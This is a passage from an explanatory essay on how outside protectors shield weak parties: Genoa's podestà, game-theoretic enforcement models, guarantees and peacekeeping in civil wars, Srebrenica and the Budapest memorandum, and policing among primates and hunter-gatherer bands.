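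Prosperity made the problem worse, as it had under the consuls, because the gain from seizing Genoa grew with the city's wealth while the punishment for a failed rebellion was limited. A richer city was also worth more to a podestà who might seize it. In the example with a podestà of strength 3, doubling the city's value to him raises the lowest safe wage from 18.6 to about 37. Newly rich families outside the old clans formed their own armed factions too, which made the balance harder to maintain. From 1311 the city tried submitting to a strong military ruler, at first the king of Germany. Genoa had 39 revolts and civil wars in the two centuries after 1339.

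A different kind of protector made some people's property safer during those centuries. Venice defeated Genoa in 1381, leaving Genoa unable to repay its debts, so it handed control of various taxes to its creditors. They organized themselves as the Bank of San Giorgio, which came to administer most of the towns under Genoese rule. Together, the creditors had become strong enough to protect themselves. Machiavelli wrote in 1532 that anyone who took over Genoa had to respect the bank's rights because it possessed "arms, money, and influence."

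### When the strongest thief keeps order

The podestà had a contract, a wage and auditors. In *The Emergence of Enforcement*, Anderlini, Felli and Piccione (2024) asked how an enforcer could appear in a society without these, where stronger people can take from weaker ones. In their model, the strongest thief can end up preventing everyone else from stealing.

The ranking of power is fixed, and one agent is stronger than all the others. The rest may form a single chain from strong to weak, or several branches whose members have no power over those in other branches. In the first period, every agent with someone below it chooses whether to cooperate or to arm. An agent that cooperates increases its resources but cannot steal later. These choices are public and irreversible. In the second period, the armed agents steal.

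The model assumes that a thief loses something by stealing, and that this loss rises faster as the amount grows, so the thief stops before taking everything. The loss is smaller when the victim has stolen from others. The model also assumes that stealing brings a larger gain than cooperating when nobody stronger is around to punish it.

Consider two agents with 100 each, who would have 110 each if both cooperated. The stronger one can do better by arming and taking 80 from the weaker, at a cost of 60. It ends up with 120 and the weaker one with 20. (The paper gives this cost as 40 in one passage and 60 in another. Its cost formula gives 60, and the argument works with either figure.)

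If there is a third agent above both of them and the first two cooperate, the top agent takes 40 from each, leaving each with 70. If the middle agent instead arms and takes 80 from the weakest, robbing the middle agent now takes the fewest resources, so the top agent takes 120 from it and leaves the weakest alone. After spending 60 on its own theft, the middle agent has nothing left (100 + 80 − 60 − 120). It therefore prefers to cooperate and keep 70. The weakest agent also keeps 70, compared with 20 when there was no third agent.

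The top agent has promised nothing and does not care about the weakest, but its threat is believable because robbing the middle agent becomes its most profitable option once the middle agent has stolen.

Anderlini and colleagues proved that this can happen under any ranking with one agent at the top, provided there are enough agents. Everyone below the top cooperates in the resulting equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing their choice alone. Having more agents helps because the top agent takes the same total however many share the loss, so each agent below loses 40 if there are two of them but only 2 if there are forty.

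But being numerous can also protect thieves. Imagine twenty separate pairs below the top agent, each with a stronger and a weaker member. If all twenty stronger members steal 80 from their partners, the top agent takes 120 in total, or 6 from each thief. Each thief ends up with 114 (100 + 80 − 60 − 6) but would have 110 if it alone switched to cooperating, so none switches. Universal theft and universal cooperation are both equilibria, and the model does not determine which will occur.

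The top agent even has a reason to prefer the theft. Under the paper's cost formula, it nets 45 when the twenty steal and only 20 when everyone cooperates, because the formula assigns a lower cost to taking stolen goods. In a single chain of command, however, at most two agents steal in any equilibrium. If three in a row stole, the middle one would lose more to the thief above than it took from the thief below, so it would do better to cooperate.

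The weakest assumption is probably that robbers are easier to rob. It makes most sense when loot is easy to store and carry, like grain. But a successful robber could spend the loot on guards and become harder to rob. Anderlini and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but leave it out because they want to explain how order begins, before anyone can organize elaborate defences. Their argument depends on the assumption, because if robbers are no easier to rob than anyone else, nearly any pattern of theft can be an equilibrium.

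### How unequal the factions can be

The podestà's method works only when the clans are fairly equal. If the larger force always wins, his strength must exceed the gap between the clans, or he cannot save the weaker one. It must also be less than the weaker clan's strength, or he could defeat that clan alone and demand concessions in return for his help against the other. If the clans have strengths of 6 and 4, his must be between 2 and 4. If they have strengths of 6 and 3, his would have to be both above and below 3, which is impossible. So the method fails once one clan is at least twice as strong as the other. The limit is less exact when the larger force doesn't always win, but the weaker clan still has to contribute substantial force.

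Anderlini and colleagues' enforcer can protect agents with no power at all, however unequal the others are. But nobody can restrain the enforcer itself. It leaves the others most of what they have only because taking more would require too much effort, and it would take everything if stealing became easy enough. The result also depends on having a single most powerful agent, though Anderlini and colleagues expect that a group of equally powerful agents could play the same role, but only if its members coordinated.

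## Outside guarantors between states and in civil wars

Genoa's clans could hire a podestà because they shared a council and a treasury. Warring states don't share these, and neither do a government and the rebels trying to overthrow it, so any protector has to come from abroad. That protector would be risking its own soldiers and would have other reasons to stay out. Scholars of international relations have therefore concentrated on what makes a guarantor's promise to fight believable.

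Guarantors usually make their promises credible by stationing soldiers in the place they have promised to protect. A small force, which strategists call a tripwire, cannot stop a large army, but the attacker would have to kill some of its soldiers, which would give their government a strong reason to send more. Without a tripwire, the guarantor can decide after the attack whether to keep its promise, and the attacker knows this.

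### Why disarming is dangerous

Between 1940 and 1990, 55 percent of wars between states ended through negotiation, but only 20 percent of civil wars did. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, argued that the commitment problem is worse in civil wars because the peace terms create it. After a war between states, each side keeps its army and withdraws behind its own border, but after a civil war the country can have only one army. Each side has to give up its soldiers and territory when no neutral police or courts exist, and so loses the ability to punish or survive cheating by the other side.

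Walter observed that even a disarmament plan 95 percent free of risk might not be safe enough. Suppose a rebel movement values continued fighting at 30, an honoured settlement at 50, and being massacred after it disarms at −400. A 5 percent risk of massacre reduces the value of the settlement to 27.5 (0.95 × 50 − 0.05 × 400), so the rebels keep fighting even though both sides like the terms. A guarantor who cut the risk to 1 percent would raise the value to 45.5, which is enough for the rebels to sign.

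Disarming in stages does not solve the problem, because at some stage one side becomes too weak to defend itself, and its enemy can wait until then to attack. New institutions help little either, since they are untested and staffed by former enemies.

Walter set three requirements for a credible guarantee. The guarantor must have its own interest in keeping the promise, such as investments, an alliance or old colonial ties. It must have enough force to punish whichever side cheats. And it must show its resolve in advance, for instance by stationing troops at the camps where rebels hand in their weapons. In the deterrence condition, meeting the first and third requirements raises q, the attacker's estimate of the chance of intervention, and meeting the second raises L, the loss that intervention would inflict.

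### Walter's forty-one wars

Walter tested the argument on 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990. Seventeen had formal peace talks, and eight of those ended in a settlement that lasted at least five years. An outside power guaranteed six of the eight settlements, and she found no guaranteed settlement that failed. Of the other eleven wars with talks, only Colombia's in 1958 and Yemen's in 1970 ended in a lasting settlement. In both wars, the two sides had bought the loyalty of generals or tribes and had no organized armies of their own to disband, so neither side had to become defenceless for a time.

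The six guarantees ranged from a promise to an occupying army:

| Settlement | Outside guarantee | Protection within the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Sudan, 1972 | Personal promise by the Ethiopian emperor, Haile Selassie | Southern regional government with its own revenue; southern command shared equally |
| Zimbabwe, 1979 | 1,200 Commonwealth troops | Free elections; a fifth of lower-house seats for whites, who also kept control of the air force |
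| Nicaragua, 1989 | 260 unarmed UN peacekeepers and 800 Venezuelan paratroopers | Elections; self-policed zones for the rebels; the outgoing president's brother kept command of the army |
| Dominican Republic, 1965 | Guarantee that Walter rated as moderate | Extensive sharing of political and military power |
| Lebanon, 1958 | 14,000 American troops | Coalition cabinet of four |
| Lebanon, 1976 | Large, mainly Syrian force | No political terms |

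Outside guarantees tended to be strongest where the agreement itself gave the parties the least protection. A weak party that keeps some of its own soldiers, as the southern Sudanese did, can manage with a weaker outside guarantee.

Mediation had little effect on the outcome. Only half of the successful settlements had a mediator, and Walter concluded that mediators are only as effective as the guarantees their governments will offer. She credited the success of the Zimbabwe talks more to Britain's willingness to send troops than to the skill of the British chairman, Lord Carrington. Robert Mugabe, one of the rebel leaders, called the troops at the assembly camps "the really vital element" because they kept the Rhodesian army from attacking his men there.

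Guarantors may volunteer only when a war is about to end anyway. Walter tried to rule this out by looking only at the 17 wars with talks, and guarantees still predicted success far better than the length or deadliness of the war. She also looked for settlements in which the parties had agreed on everything except a guarantee. Uganda's accord of December 1985 divided up the army and the military council but had no guarantor, and the rebels went on to win the war outright. These checks help, but they don't settle the question, because a government deciding whether to send troops knows things about the negotiations that no dataset records.

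Walter, in *Committing to Peace* (2002), extended the count to 1992. Sixty-two percent of negotiations produced a signed agreement, but the parties never carried out almost half of those agreements. She wrote that guaranteed talks in this larger set "almost always" succeeded, rather than always. She also added a second requirement, that each side be guaranteed a share of power in the first postwar government.

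Six cases are not many, and some of them look worse over a longer period. Historians usually date Lebanon's civil war from 1975 to 1990, so it is generous to call the 1976 agreement a success. The Sudanese peace lasted nine years after Haile Selassie lost his throne in 1974, until Sudan's president abolished the southern government and the war resumed. In Zimbabwe the Commonwealth troops left in 1980, and from 1983 Mugabe's army killed thousands of civilians in Matabeleland, which supported a rival liberation movement. A guarantor can see two armies through demobilization, which takes months, but the side that gave up its weapons may need protection for decades.

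### What peacekeepers achieve

Most guarantees now come from the United Nations (UN), whose peacekeepers are soldiers, police and unarmed observers lent by member states. They usually deploy with the consent of the government concerned. Page Fortna, a political scientist, compared how long peace lasted after civil wars with and without peacekeepers, using a model that estimates the risk, at each point after a ceasefire, that war will resume (Fortna, 2004). In an interview with Legatis (2011), in *Q&A*, she said that peacekeeping halves that risk, even though missions are short of money and staff and often have ambiguous orders. Peacekeepers deter a return to war and reassure each side about the other's intentions. In her later book she added that they stop accidents from escalating and make it harder for the winner of an election to shut out the loser. Only deterrence requires much force.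 In *Interstate Peacekeeping* (Fortna, 2004), she found that peacekeepers also help after wars between states.

Keeping a ceasefire is easier than protecting people during a war. Hultman, Kathman and Shannon (2013), in *United Nations Peacekeeping and Civilian Protection in Civil War*, compared monthly figures on UN personnel with monthly counts of civilians killed in African conflicts from 1991 to 2008. Combatants deliberately killed fewer civilians where the UN had more troops and police, but killed more where it had more observers, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Do UN Peacekeepers Stop Atrocities*. The observers may not have caused the additional killings, since the Security Council, the UN body that authorizes missions, may send observers to wars where it is unwilling to risk anything stronger. Still, the result fits the idea that a protector who can see abuse but cannot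 punish it has little effect.

In *UN Peacekeeping and Violence in Civil Wars*, the same three researchers, Hultman, Kathman and Shannon, then studied battle deaths in African civil wars from 1992 to 2011. With no UN troops, a government and a rebel group fighting each other suffered almost 22 combat deaths a month between them. With 10,000 troops, the number fell to about six. For a government fighting five rebel groups, about the average in months with a UN mission present, that would mean some 80 fewer deaths a month. More police and observers made no such difference, probably because only the troops stand between the armies.

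In 2014, Kocher published a critical re-analysis of the 2013 study, and Hultman and colleagues replied the following year. A later review, *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace* (Walter, Howard and Fortna, 2020), argued that the evidence was strong enough for researchers to stop asking whether peacekeeping works and ask how, when and why it does. Two of its three authors had produced some of the best-known evidence, though many other researchers have reached similar conclusions with different data.

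### Missions do not go to wars at random

The main statistical difficulty is that the Security Council chooses where to send peacekeepers. In a hypothetical set of 200 countries, half are at high risk of returning to war and half are at low risk. Without peacekeepers, 60 percent of the high-risk countries and 20 percent of the low-risk ones would return to war, and peacekeepers halve both rates. If the UN sends missions to 80 high-risk countries and 20 low-risk ones, 26 percent of the countries with peacekeepers return to war, compared with 28 percent of those without. Comparing only these two numbers would suggest that peacekeepers achieve almost nothing. If the UN preferred low-risk countries, the same comparison would exaggerate the peacekeepers' effect.

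Fortna dealt with this by first studying where peacekeepers go, and found that they tend to go to the harder cases. She then controlled for factors that might affect both the decision to send them and the chance of peace, such as how the war ended and how poor the country was. Gilligan and Sergenti (2008) instead matched each case that had a UN mission with similar cases that had none. They found that missions made peace last longer after a war, but did not find that missions sent during a war shortened it. Both methods can only account for measured differences.

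A third method is to study missions that grew for reasons unrelated to the war. In *The Promise of Peacekeeping*, Carnegie and Mikulaschek (2020) relied on two rotations. African countries take turns on the Security Council, and the Council's presidency changes every month in alphabetical order. Members use these positions to get more peacekeepers sent to their own region. A civil war may therefore get extra peacekeepers because a country in its region has a seat or the presidency, and the researchers could check whether killings then fell. According to The World's *Peacekeeping work* (2020), each extra hundred peacekeepers prevented 17 civilian casualties a month if they were sent because of the presidency, and 12 if they were sent because of membership.

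The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The appendix to *The Promise of Peacekeeping* covers 2,894 months of conflict from 1989 to 2014, excluding the Rwandan genocide. Its estimates range from about 3 to 15 fewer deaths a month per hundred peacekeepers. In one set of results, an ordinary comparison gives only one fewer death, which could easily be chance, while the rotation method gives between six and eight. That gap would be expected if peacekeepers usually go to the worst places. But the rotation doesn't predict the size of missions very well, and most of the estimates fall short of the usual statistical standard for this method. A Council member might also press for sanctions or talks, which could reduce the killing without any peacekeepers.

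Carnegie and Mikulaschek's most important finding for weak parties is that peacekeepers reduced killings by rebels but had almost no effect on killings by governments. The World's explanation is that a mission depends on the host government's cooperation, which the government can withdraw, while rebels have no similar power over the mission. In most civil wars the government is the stronger party, so peacekeepers have mainly restrained the weaker side.

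Ituri, a district in eastern Congo, shows what more force can do. Until April 2003, fewer than ten UN observers watched over more than four million people there. About 700 Uruguayan soldiers then arrived, but the militias outnumbered them, and they could protect little more than their own base. By November the UN had 4,500 troops there, with attack helicopters and armoured vehicles. When a militia killed 65 civilians that October, the new force spread out faster and stepped up its patrols. After an ambush killed nine peacekeepers in 2005, the UN force dismantled a militia headquarters and ordered the militias to disarm, and about 15,000 fighters eventually did. Firepower may matter less elsewhere. Phayal's *Force vs. Legitimacy* compared places in Darfur before and after peacekeepers arrived, and found that their presence helped but a greater capacity for force did not.

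### When protection encourages the weak to fight

A protector lets the weak party hold out for better terms, but may also tempt it to start a fight it could not win alone. Alan Kuperman made this argument about humanitarian intervention in 2008, comparing the effect to moral hazard in insurance, where insured people take more risks. He argued that Bosnia's Muslim leaders pressed ahead with independence in 1992, despite expecting Serb violence, because they also expected outside help. In Kosovo, Albanian leaders relied on peaceful resistance for most of the 1990s. The Kosovo Liberation Army then attacked Serbian police, and some of its leaders later admitted they had known that Serbia would retaliate against civilians. NATO bombed Serbia in 1999 and Kosovo got rid of Serbian rule, but only after Serbian forces had killed thousands of Albanians and driven out hundreds of thousands more.

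A minority's temptation to rebel depends on how likely outsiders are to intervene. Suppose it values life under a hostile government at 20, a rebellion with intervention at 100, and a rebellion without it at -60. It then gains by rebelling if the probability of intervention is above 50 percent. In the first example of a protector, with a prize of 100, the strong party stopped attacking once that probability passed 40 percent. If both examples apply, only a probability between 40 and 50 percent prevents both attack and rebellion, and both sides would have to estimate it correctly.

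Critics doubt that hopes of rescue explain many rebellions. In early 1992 Bosnia's leaders had few precedents for a humanitarian rescue, and their alternative was to stay in a Yugoslavia dominated by Serbia, which had just fought a war in Croatia. Alex Bellamy and Paul Williams argued in 2012 that rebellions and mass killings had not become more common as support for humanitarian intervention grew. That is evidence against a large overall effect, but it doesn't settle what happened in Kosovo, where the rebels' own statements support Kuperman's argument.

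Kuperman proposed that outsiders refuse to help groups whose violence provokes a crackdown, unless the state's response is grossly disproportionate, and that they put more effort into rewarding peaceful movements. This is a conditional guarantee, with q high for an unprovoked attack and low for a provoked one. It requires the protector to work out who started the fighting, which both sides have a strong incentive to hide.

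### Whether a protector should take sides

A neutral outsider may be hard to believe, even though people usually want one. Andrew Kydd showed why in a 2003 paper on mediators. Suppose country A can offer its rival B either 20 or 50. A tough B will fight unless it gets 50, while a soft B will accept 20. A doesn't know which it faces, but the mediator does. A mediator who cares only about peace will always say B is tough, because a larger offer never makes war more likely. A therefore learns nothing from this mediator. A mediator who favours A wants A to give up as little as possible, so A has good reason to believe this mediator's warning that B will fight.

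Kydd's argument is about information, so it applies to mediators rather than to protectors who use force. But Walter similarly concluded that guarantors' promises are more believable when they have interests of their own at stake. Neutral outsiders may have too little reason to fight for anyone.

Bias can also make a third party less effective. Kydd (2006) found that mediators who need to build trust between two sides do better if they are not strongly biased towards either. Nomikos (2019), in *Perceptions of Bias and Local-Level Peacekeeping*, argues that peacekeepers stop quarrels between families and clans from turning violent by giving both groups a reason to cooperate, which is difficult for an outsider whom one clan sees as friendly to its enemy. A weak party's main concern is which side the bias favours. The peacekeepers in Carnegie and Mikulaschek's study depended on governments,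 and the people those governments attacked got little protection.

### How peace talks can encourage arming

The danger of war discourages states from arming, so reducing that danger may encourage them to arm more. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli, Ramsay and Squintani, 2019) models this effect. Suppose weapons cost a state 10 and bring it an extra 30 if a dispute is settled, but a loss of 60 if the dispute ends in war. If an armed state's disputes end in war 40 percent of the time, arming leaves it 16 worse off on average (0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 60 − 10), so it stays unarmed. If peace talks cut the risk of war to 10 percent, arming leaves it 11 better off. Each dispute with an armed state is then less likely to end in war, but more states are armed, so in the paper's model direct talks between rivals can lead to more wars overall.

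In a mathematical model, a mediator who hears each side in private, and proposes terms without passing on everything they have heard, can reduce the risk of war in each dispute without making weapons more rewarding. Nobody has shown that real mediators behave this way. But the model gives designers of any protective arrangement a reason to also check whether the strong party will use a safer peace to get stronger.

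### Srebrenica and Budapest

In April 1993 the Security Council declared Srebrenica, a Bosnian Muslim town surrounded by Serb forces, a "safe area". The defenders agreed to hand over weapons to the UN, though they kept many. UN commanders estimated that they needed 34,000 more troops to deter attacks on Bosnia's safe areas, but the Council authorized 7,600. By July 1995 a few hundred lightly armed Dutch soldiers were guarding Srebrenica, with orders that let them use force mainly in self-defence.

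When the Serbs attacked, the defenders asked for their weapons back, and the Dutch refused. NATO aircraft dropped a few bombs on 11 July, but the air strikes stopped after the Serbs threatened to kill Dutch soldiers they had taken hostage. The town fell that day. Serb forces killed more than 8,000 Bosniaks (Bosnian Muslims), according to *The Efficacy of UN Peacekeeping in Reducing Violence against Civilians*. The defenders had taken the risk that Walter described by giving up weapons in return for protection. The Dutch soldiers should have acted as a tripwire that drew in more force, but the danger to them became a reason to hold it back.

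Ukraine's protectors had ample military force but never promised to use it. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine was left with the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes. Ukraine agreed to give up the weapons, and in return Russia, the United States and Britain signed a memorandum in Budapest in December 1994. They promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it, to seek help from the Security Council if anyone used or threatened to use nuclear weapons against it, and to consult one another if questions arose about these commitments. American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" might have implied a duty to fight.

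Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. The United States and Britain responded with sanctions and later with large supplies of weapons, but they did not send troops to fight. Russia, the most likely attacker, was one of the memorandum's three signatories and had a veto in the Security Council, the only body from which the others had promised to seek help. The memorandum had no inspectors or tripwire and set no penalty for breaking it.

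### Guarantees and peacekeeping in 2025 and 2026

Ukraine has since asked for firmer guarantees, and draft peace terms that its government made public in December 2025 included some modelled on NATO's promise of mutual defence. In January 2026 Britain and France signed a declaration with Ukraine that they intended to send troops there after a ceasefire. The United States was to lead the monitoring of the ceasefire. Russia replied that it would treat such troops as legitimate targets. Because the troops were to arrive only after a ceasefire, Russia could keep them out by continuing to fight. The December draft would also have let Ukraine keep an army of 800,000, so Ukraine, unlike the rebels in Walter's cases, would not have had to depend on its guarantors alone.

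The UN now has less protection to offer. The Balsillie School of International Affairs' *Protecting Civilians in Turbulent Times* (2025) counted more than 100 active armed conflicts and described the Security Council as paralysed by disputes among the great powers. In October 2025, UN officials said that a lack of money, largely US funding, would force them to withdraw about a quarter of their more than 50,000 peacekeeping troops and police. The Council had decided in August that the mission in southern Lebanon, in place since 1978, would end on 31 December 2026.

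## Why bystanders defend the weak in animal and early human groups

Monkeys and apes sometimes break up fights between other members of their group, without the pay or mandate that UN peacekeepers have. Animal researchers use "policing" to mean a bystander's intervention that stops a fight, and call it impartial when it favours neither side. Policing is hard to explain by natural selection, because the animal that steps in risks a bite while the whole group enjoys the calm. Since monkeys and apes do it, protectors probably existed before states and before humans.

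### What a bystander loses when a bully wins

The evolutionary biologist Sergey Gavrilets argued in *On the evolutionary origins of the egalitarian syndrome* (2012) that a bystander can have a selfish reason to help a victim, because the bully is also the bystander's competitor.

His model starts with a group in which members differ in strength and nobody helps anyone. When one animal (the owner) finds food or other resources, another (the bully) may try to take them. Each judges, with some error, which of them is stronger, and then fights or backs down. When fighting is harmful enough, weak owners evolve to give up without a fight, and the strong end up with most of the resources.

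They also have most of the offspring. An animal's share of the group's offspring is R^β divided by the sum of R^β over all members, where R is an animal's resources. The exponent β measures how steeply reproduction rises with resources. If β is 1, an animal with twice the resources has twice the offspring, and if β is 2, it has four times as many.

In an example Gavrilets gave Science Illustrated for *Are we hardwired to cooperate or bully?*, A, B and C have one unit of food each, so each has a third of the offspring. If A takes B's unit, A has 2, B has 0 and C has 1. With β equal to 2, A's share of the offspring rises to 80 percent (4 out of 5) and C's falls to 20 percent, although nobody has attacked C or taken its food. With β equal to 3, C's share would fall to 11 percent. If β were 1, C would lose nothing and have no reason to interfere.

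Each bystander's loss shrinks as the group grows. If β is 2 and every member of a group of N starts with one unit, the theft leaves each bystander with a share of 1/(N + 2) instead of 1/N. The last column below gives the largest fraction of its resources that a bystander could give up to prevent the theft and still come out ahead, if its help always worked.

| Group size | Bystander's share without the theft | Share after the theft | Most it could afford to pay |
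|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33.3% | 20.0% | 29% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 8.3% | 10% |
| 30 | 3.3% | 3.1% | 3% |
| 84 | 1.19% | 1.16% | 1% |

If its help often fails, a bystander can lose even less before helping stops being worthwhile. In the group of three, a bystander whose help works half the time could lose at most about 17 percent.

Gavrilets then let one bystander watch each dispute and decide whether to join the owner. The bystander never gets any of the disputed resource, so it can gain only by keeping the bully from getting an advantage. In his simulations, a fight harmed the losers by two to eight times the value of the disputed unit, and even the winners by at least a fifth of that value. A helper therefore has to be fairly sure of winning, which depends on how well weak animals fight together. The model multiplies the average strength of two allies by 2^α, so they equal the sum of their strengths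 if α is 1 and can match a bully eight times as strong as their average if α is 3.

Gavrilets found that helping evolved only when α was at least 3. It evolved more readily in small groups, in groups with steep hierarchies, and where animals could judge one another's strength accurately. Once helping evolved, bullying became much rarer and inequality fell sharply, though neither disappeared. In the model, helpers need not be related to the victim or expect a favour in return. In *Small group size promotes more egalitarian societies*, Lin and Schank (2022) reached a similar conclusion about group size using another model of animals that fight or give way.

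An α of 3 is demanding. The square law, a classical formula for battles, corresponds to an α of 2, and *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution* (Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose, 2008) used that value in an earlier model. The condition may be easier to meet in practice because several bystanders can join in at once.

A more serious problem is that the 2012 model lets the bystander help the owner or stay out, but not help the bully. In the example, C could help A rob B and split what they took. A and C would then have 1.5 units each, and C would have half of the offspring, compared with a third if it defended B. But A might keep everything once B was beaten, and a weak C could do little about it.

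The 2008 model did let bystanders join either side. Its animals became friendlier to those they had won with and more hostile to those they had fought. Alliances formed quite suddenly once the group was large enough, or once members noticed enough of one another's fights. Members of the same alliance did about equally well, however strong they were, but some alliances could do much better than others, so alliances did not necessarily reduce inequality. When the young inherited their elders' friends and enemies, a single alliance could grow to include the whole group within a few generations.

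### Cheap policing by powerful macaques

Under Gavrilets's formula, a bystander in a group of 84 has a reason to help only if helping does it almost no harm. A captive group of 84 pigtailed macaques, kept at the Yerkes primate centre in Georgia, in the United States, in the 1990s, included a few animals that could help with so little harm to themselves. *Social Structure, Robustness, and Policing Cost in a Cognitively Sophisticated Species* (Flack, de Waal and Krakauer, 2005) reports 447 impartial interventions in 156 hours of observation. In these, an animal approached a fight, stepped between the fighters or threatened both of them. The fight ended or became less intense in 42 percent of cases, and the intervening animals faced aggression only 37 times.

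Pigtailed macaques signal submission by silently baring their teeth. In *The Immuno-Dynamics of Conflict Intervention in Social Systems*, Krakauer, Page and Flack (2011) measured an animal's power by how often it received this signal and how evenly the signals came from the rest of the group. Most animals had similar power, and a few had far more. Three adult males and the top-ranking female did most of the effective policing, nearly always in fights between animals not known to be the policers' relatives. The top-ranking male had about 24 times as much power as the average animal, excluding the three male policers. He intervened 104 times, and no animal responded aggressively.

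To find out what these males contributed, researchers removed all three from the group for ten hours at a time, on randomly chosen days once every two weeks for twenty weeks, and kept them indoors with only limited contact with the others. *Policing stabilizes construction of social niches in primates* (Flack, Girvan and colleagues, 2006) reports that the remaining macaques had fewer grooming and play partners during the removals and stayed closer to their own cliques. *Robustness mechanisms in primate societies* (Flack, Krakauer and de Waal, 2005) reports that aggression became more frequent and more intense during the same removals, while friendly contact and reconciliation declined. No other animal took over the policing.

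Removing any three animals leaves the rest with fewer possible partners, so the researchers also compared the removal days with records of ordinary days from which they had deleted the three males. Removing a low-ranking female did not cause the same damage. The researchers also considered whether the remaining animals were fighting over the vacant top ranks, but subordinates attacked their superiors less often than usual. Still, the experiment covered only one captive group and about ten days of removals. The three males policed the group but were also its strongest animals, so their presence alone may have discouraged some fights.

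Flack and colleagues argued that policing may emerge only where power is very unequal, because only an animal far stronger than the others can intervene at almost no risk to itself. In their model, fighting harms a moderately unequal group more than an equal or a very unequal one. Moderate inequality makes fights more harmful because the loser of an uneven fight gets hurt more. When inequality is extreme, animals of very different strength rarely fight, and the few strongest can stop the fights that do break out. Power seems to be more evenly distributed among rhesus and long-tailed macaques, and interventions by their high-ranking animals reportedly make fights worse.

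A few policers, animals that break up others' fights, may be enough to control conflict in a group. Krakauer and colleagues modelled aggression as a contagious disease, which spreads when an animal that has been in a fight attacks a different animal. In their model, calming individual animals before they fought reduced conflict gradually, so large reductions required many animals to do the calming. Breaking up fights nearly eliminated conflict once the number of policers passed a fairly low threshold. In the Yerkes group, policers intervened effectively in fewer than a fifth of conflicts.

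Impartial policing does less for a weak animal than Gavrilets's helpers would, because it can save the victim from injury but does not return what the bully has already taken. Also, no one in the group can police the animals that do the policing.

### Chimpanzees, and rhesus macaques that take sides

Among chimpanzees, policing seems to be rare except in unsettled times. Rudolf von Rohr, Koski and colleagues (2012), in *Impartial Third-Party Interventions in Captive Chimpanzees*, studied a group of eleven at a zoo in Gossau, Switzerland, where three new females had just arrived and a younger male was overthrowing the top-ranking one. They compared it with groups at three other zoos, two of which they could follow in both stable and unstable periods:

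| Zoo | Period | Conflicts | Share policed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gossau | Unstable | 438 | 15.8% |
| Basel | Unstable | 66 | 6% |
| Chester | Unstable | 4,000 | 0.2% |
| Chester | Stable | 256 | 0 |
| Arnhem | Unstable | 376 | 2.7% |
| Arnhem | Stable | 365 | 0.8% |

At Gossau, only the two rival males policed, not the group's third male. They intervened in fights between every combination of the sexes, roughly in proportion to how often those fights occurred. If they had been trying to hold down competitors, they should have intervened mainly in fights between males, or mainly in fights between females if they had wanted to stop the new females from leaving. Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues concluded that the main function of policing is to keep the group stable, which benefits the policer too.

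The comparison between zoos is weak. At Chester and Arnhem, the researchers used records made for other studies and counted only physical interventions, so they may have missed the milder kinds they counted at Gossau. Comparing periods at the same zoo is fairer, but the Arnhem percentages come from only about ten policed conflicts in the unstable period and three in the stable one.

A third party can calm a group even when it takes sides. Beisner and McCowan (2013), in *Policing in Nonhuman Primates*, studied seven captive groups of rhesus macaques, each with more than a hundred animals, and recorded roughly 5,000 interventions. Fewer than a tenth were impartial. Groups with more impartial interventions had fewer serious injuries, and groups in which interveners more often backed the weaker animal, when it was not their relative, had less severe aggression. Beisner and McCowan proposed counting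 this kind of help as policing. They found no sign that the helpers were improving their own rank, and outside the mating season, helping did not make them more likely to mate with the animal they had helped. With only seven groups, though, some other difference between them could explain the pattern.

In their counts, bystanders who backed an animal that wasn't a relative chose the dominant one 1,462 times and the subordinate one 781 times. Joining the likely winner is safer, and it may reinforce the bystander's own place in the hierarchy. A weak rhesus macaque can therefore expect some protection from bystanders, but a bystander who takes sides is more likely to join its attacker.

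### How human bands restrain bullies

Hunter-gatherers are usually much more equal than apes. They share meat widely, and the best hunters do not get larger portions. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm explained this with what he called a reverse dominance hierarchy, in which the ordinary members of a band jointly dominate anyone who tries to dominate them. They may begin with criticism and ridicule, then ignore the bully's orders, and eventually expel or kill him. Boehm traced this behaviour to the coalitions of other primates, and the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks has extended the idea to AI systems.

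Another anthropologist, Richard Lee, recorded an extreme case among the !Kung of the Kalahari. After a man named /Twi had killed three people, the community ambushed him in daylight and shot him with poisoned arrows. Once he was dead, men and women stabbed his body with spears, so that they all shared responsibility. Poisoned arrows make a strong man nearly as vulnerable as a weak one, which gives a coalition the kind of advantage Gavrilets's model requires. Language also lets people agree on a plan before anyone has to confront the bully.

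In this arrangement the protectors and the protected are largely the same people, so there is no separate protector who could rob them or take a bribe. But a band can turn on someone who is merely unpopular, and nobody is strong enough to stop it. Boehm's evidence comes mostly from descriptions of recent foragers, who may have lived differently from people tens of thousands of years ago.

Killing a bully together also requires enough people willing to take part. Patrick Roos, Michele Gelfand, Dana Nau and Ryan Carr modelled this problem in 2013. *Game theory used to explain evolution of 'third party punishment'* (University of Maryland, 2013) describes their simulation, in which neighbours meet in pairs and choose whether to help each other at a loss to themselves. Afterwards, anyone can punish anyone else, also at a loss to the punisher. Some agents punish only those who refused to help,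 while others punish helpers, everybody or nobody. Opportunists find out which kinds of punishers live nearby before they decide whether to cooperate.

A lone responsible punisher fails to make opportunists cooperate. Suppose an opportunist loses 4 by helping, and each punisher can take 3 from anyone who refuses. With one punisher, the opportunist still does better by refusing, and the punisher ends up worse off for having punished. Two punishers would take 6, so the opportunist cooperates, and both punishers then benefit from living among cooperative neighbours. Roos and colleagues found that this kind of punishment evolves only where social ties are strong and people seldom move away. When ties are weak, punishers give one another too little support, and when people move often, a punisher's allies leave and may be replaced by people who don't cooperate.

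Even in a small, close-knit society, third parties may help without punishing. In 2022 Manvir Singh and Zachary Garfield published a study of 444 offences among the Mentawai, who live by gardening and foraging on the Indonesian island of Siberut. They found no case of a third party directly punishing the offender. Victims or their relatives usually demanded payment, and third parties often acted as mediators. Mediation can keep a quarrel from becoming a feud, but a victim with few relatives may have to accept a smaller payment.

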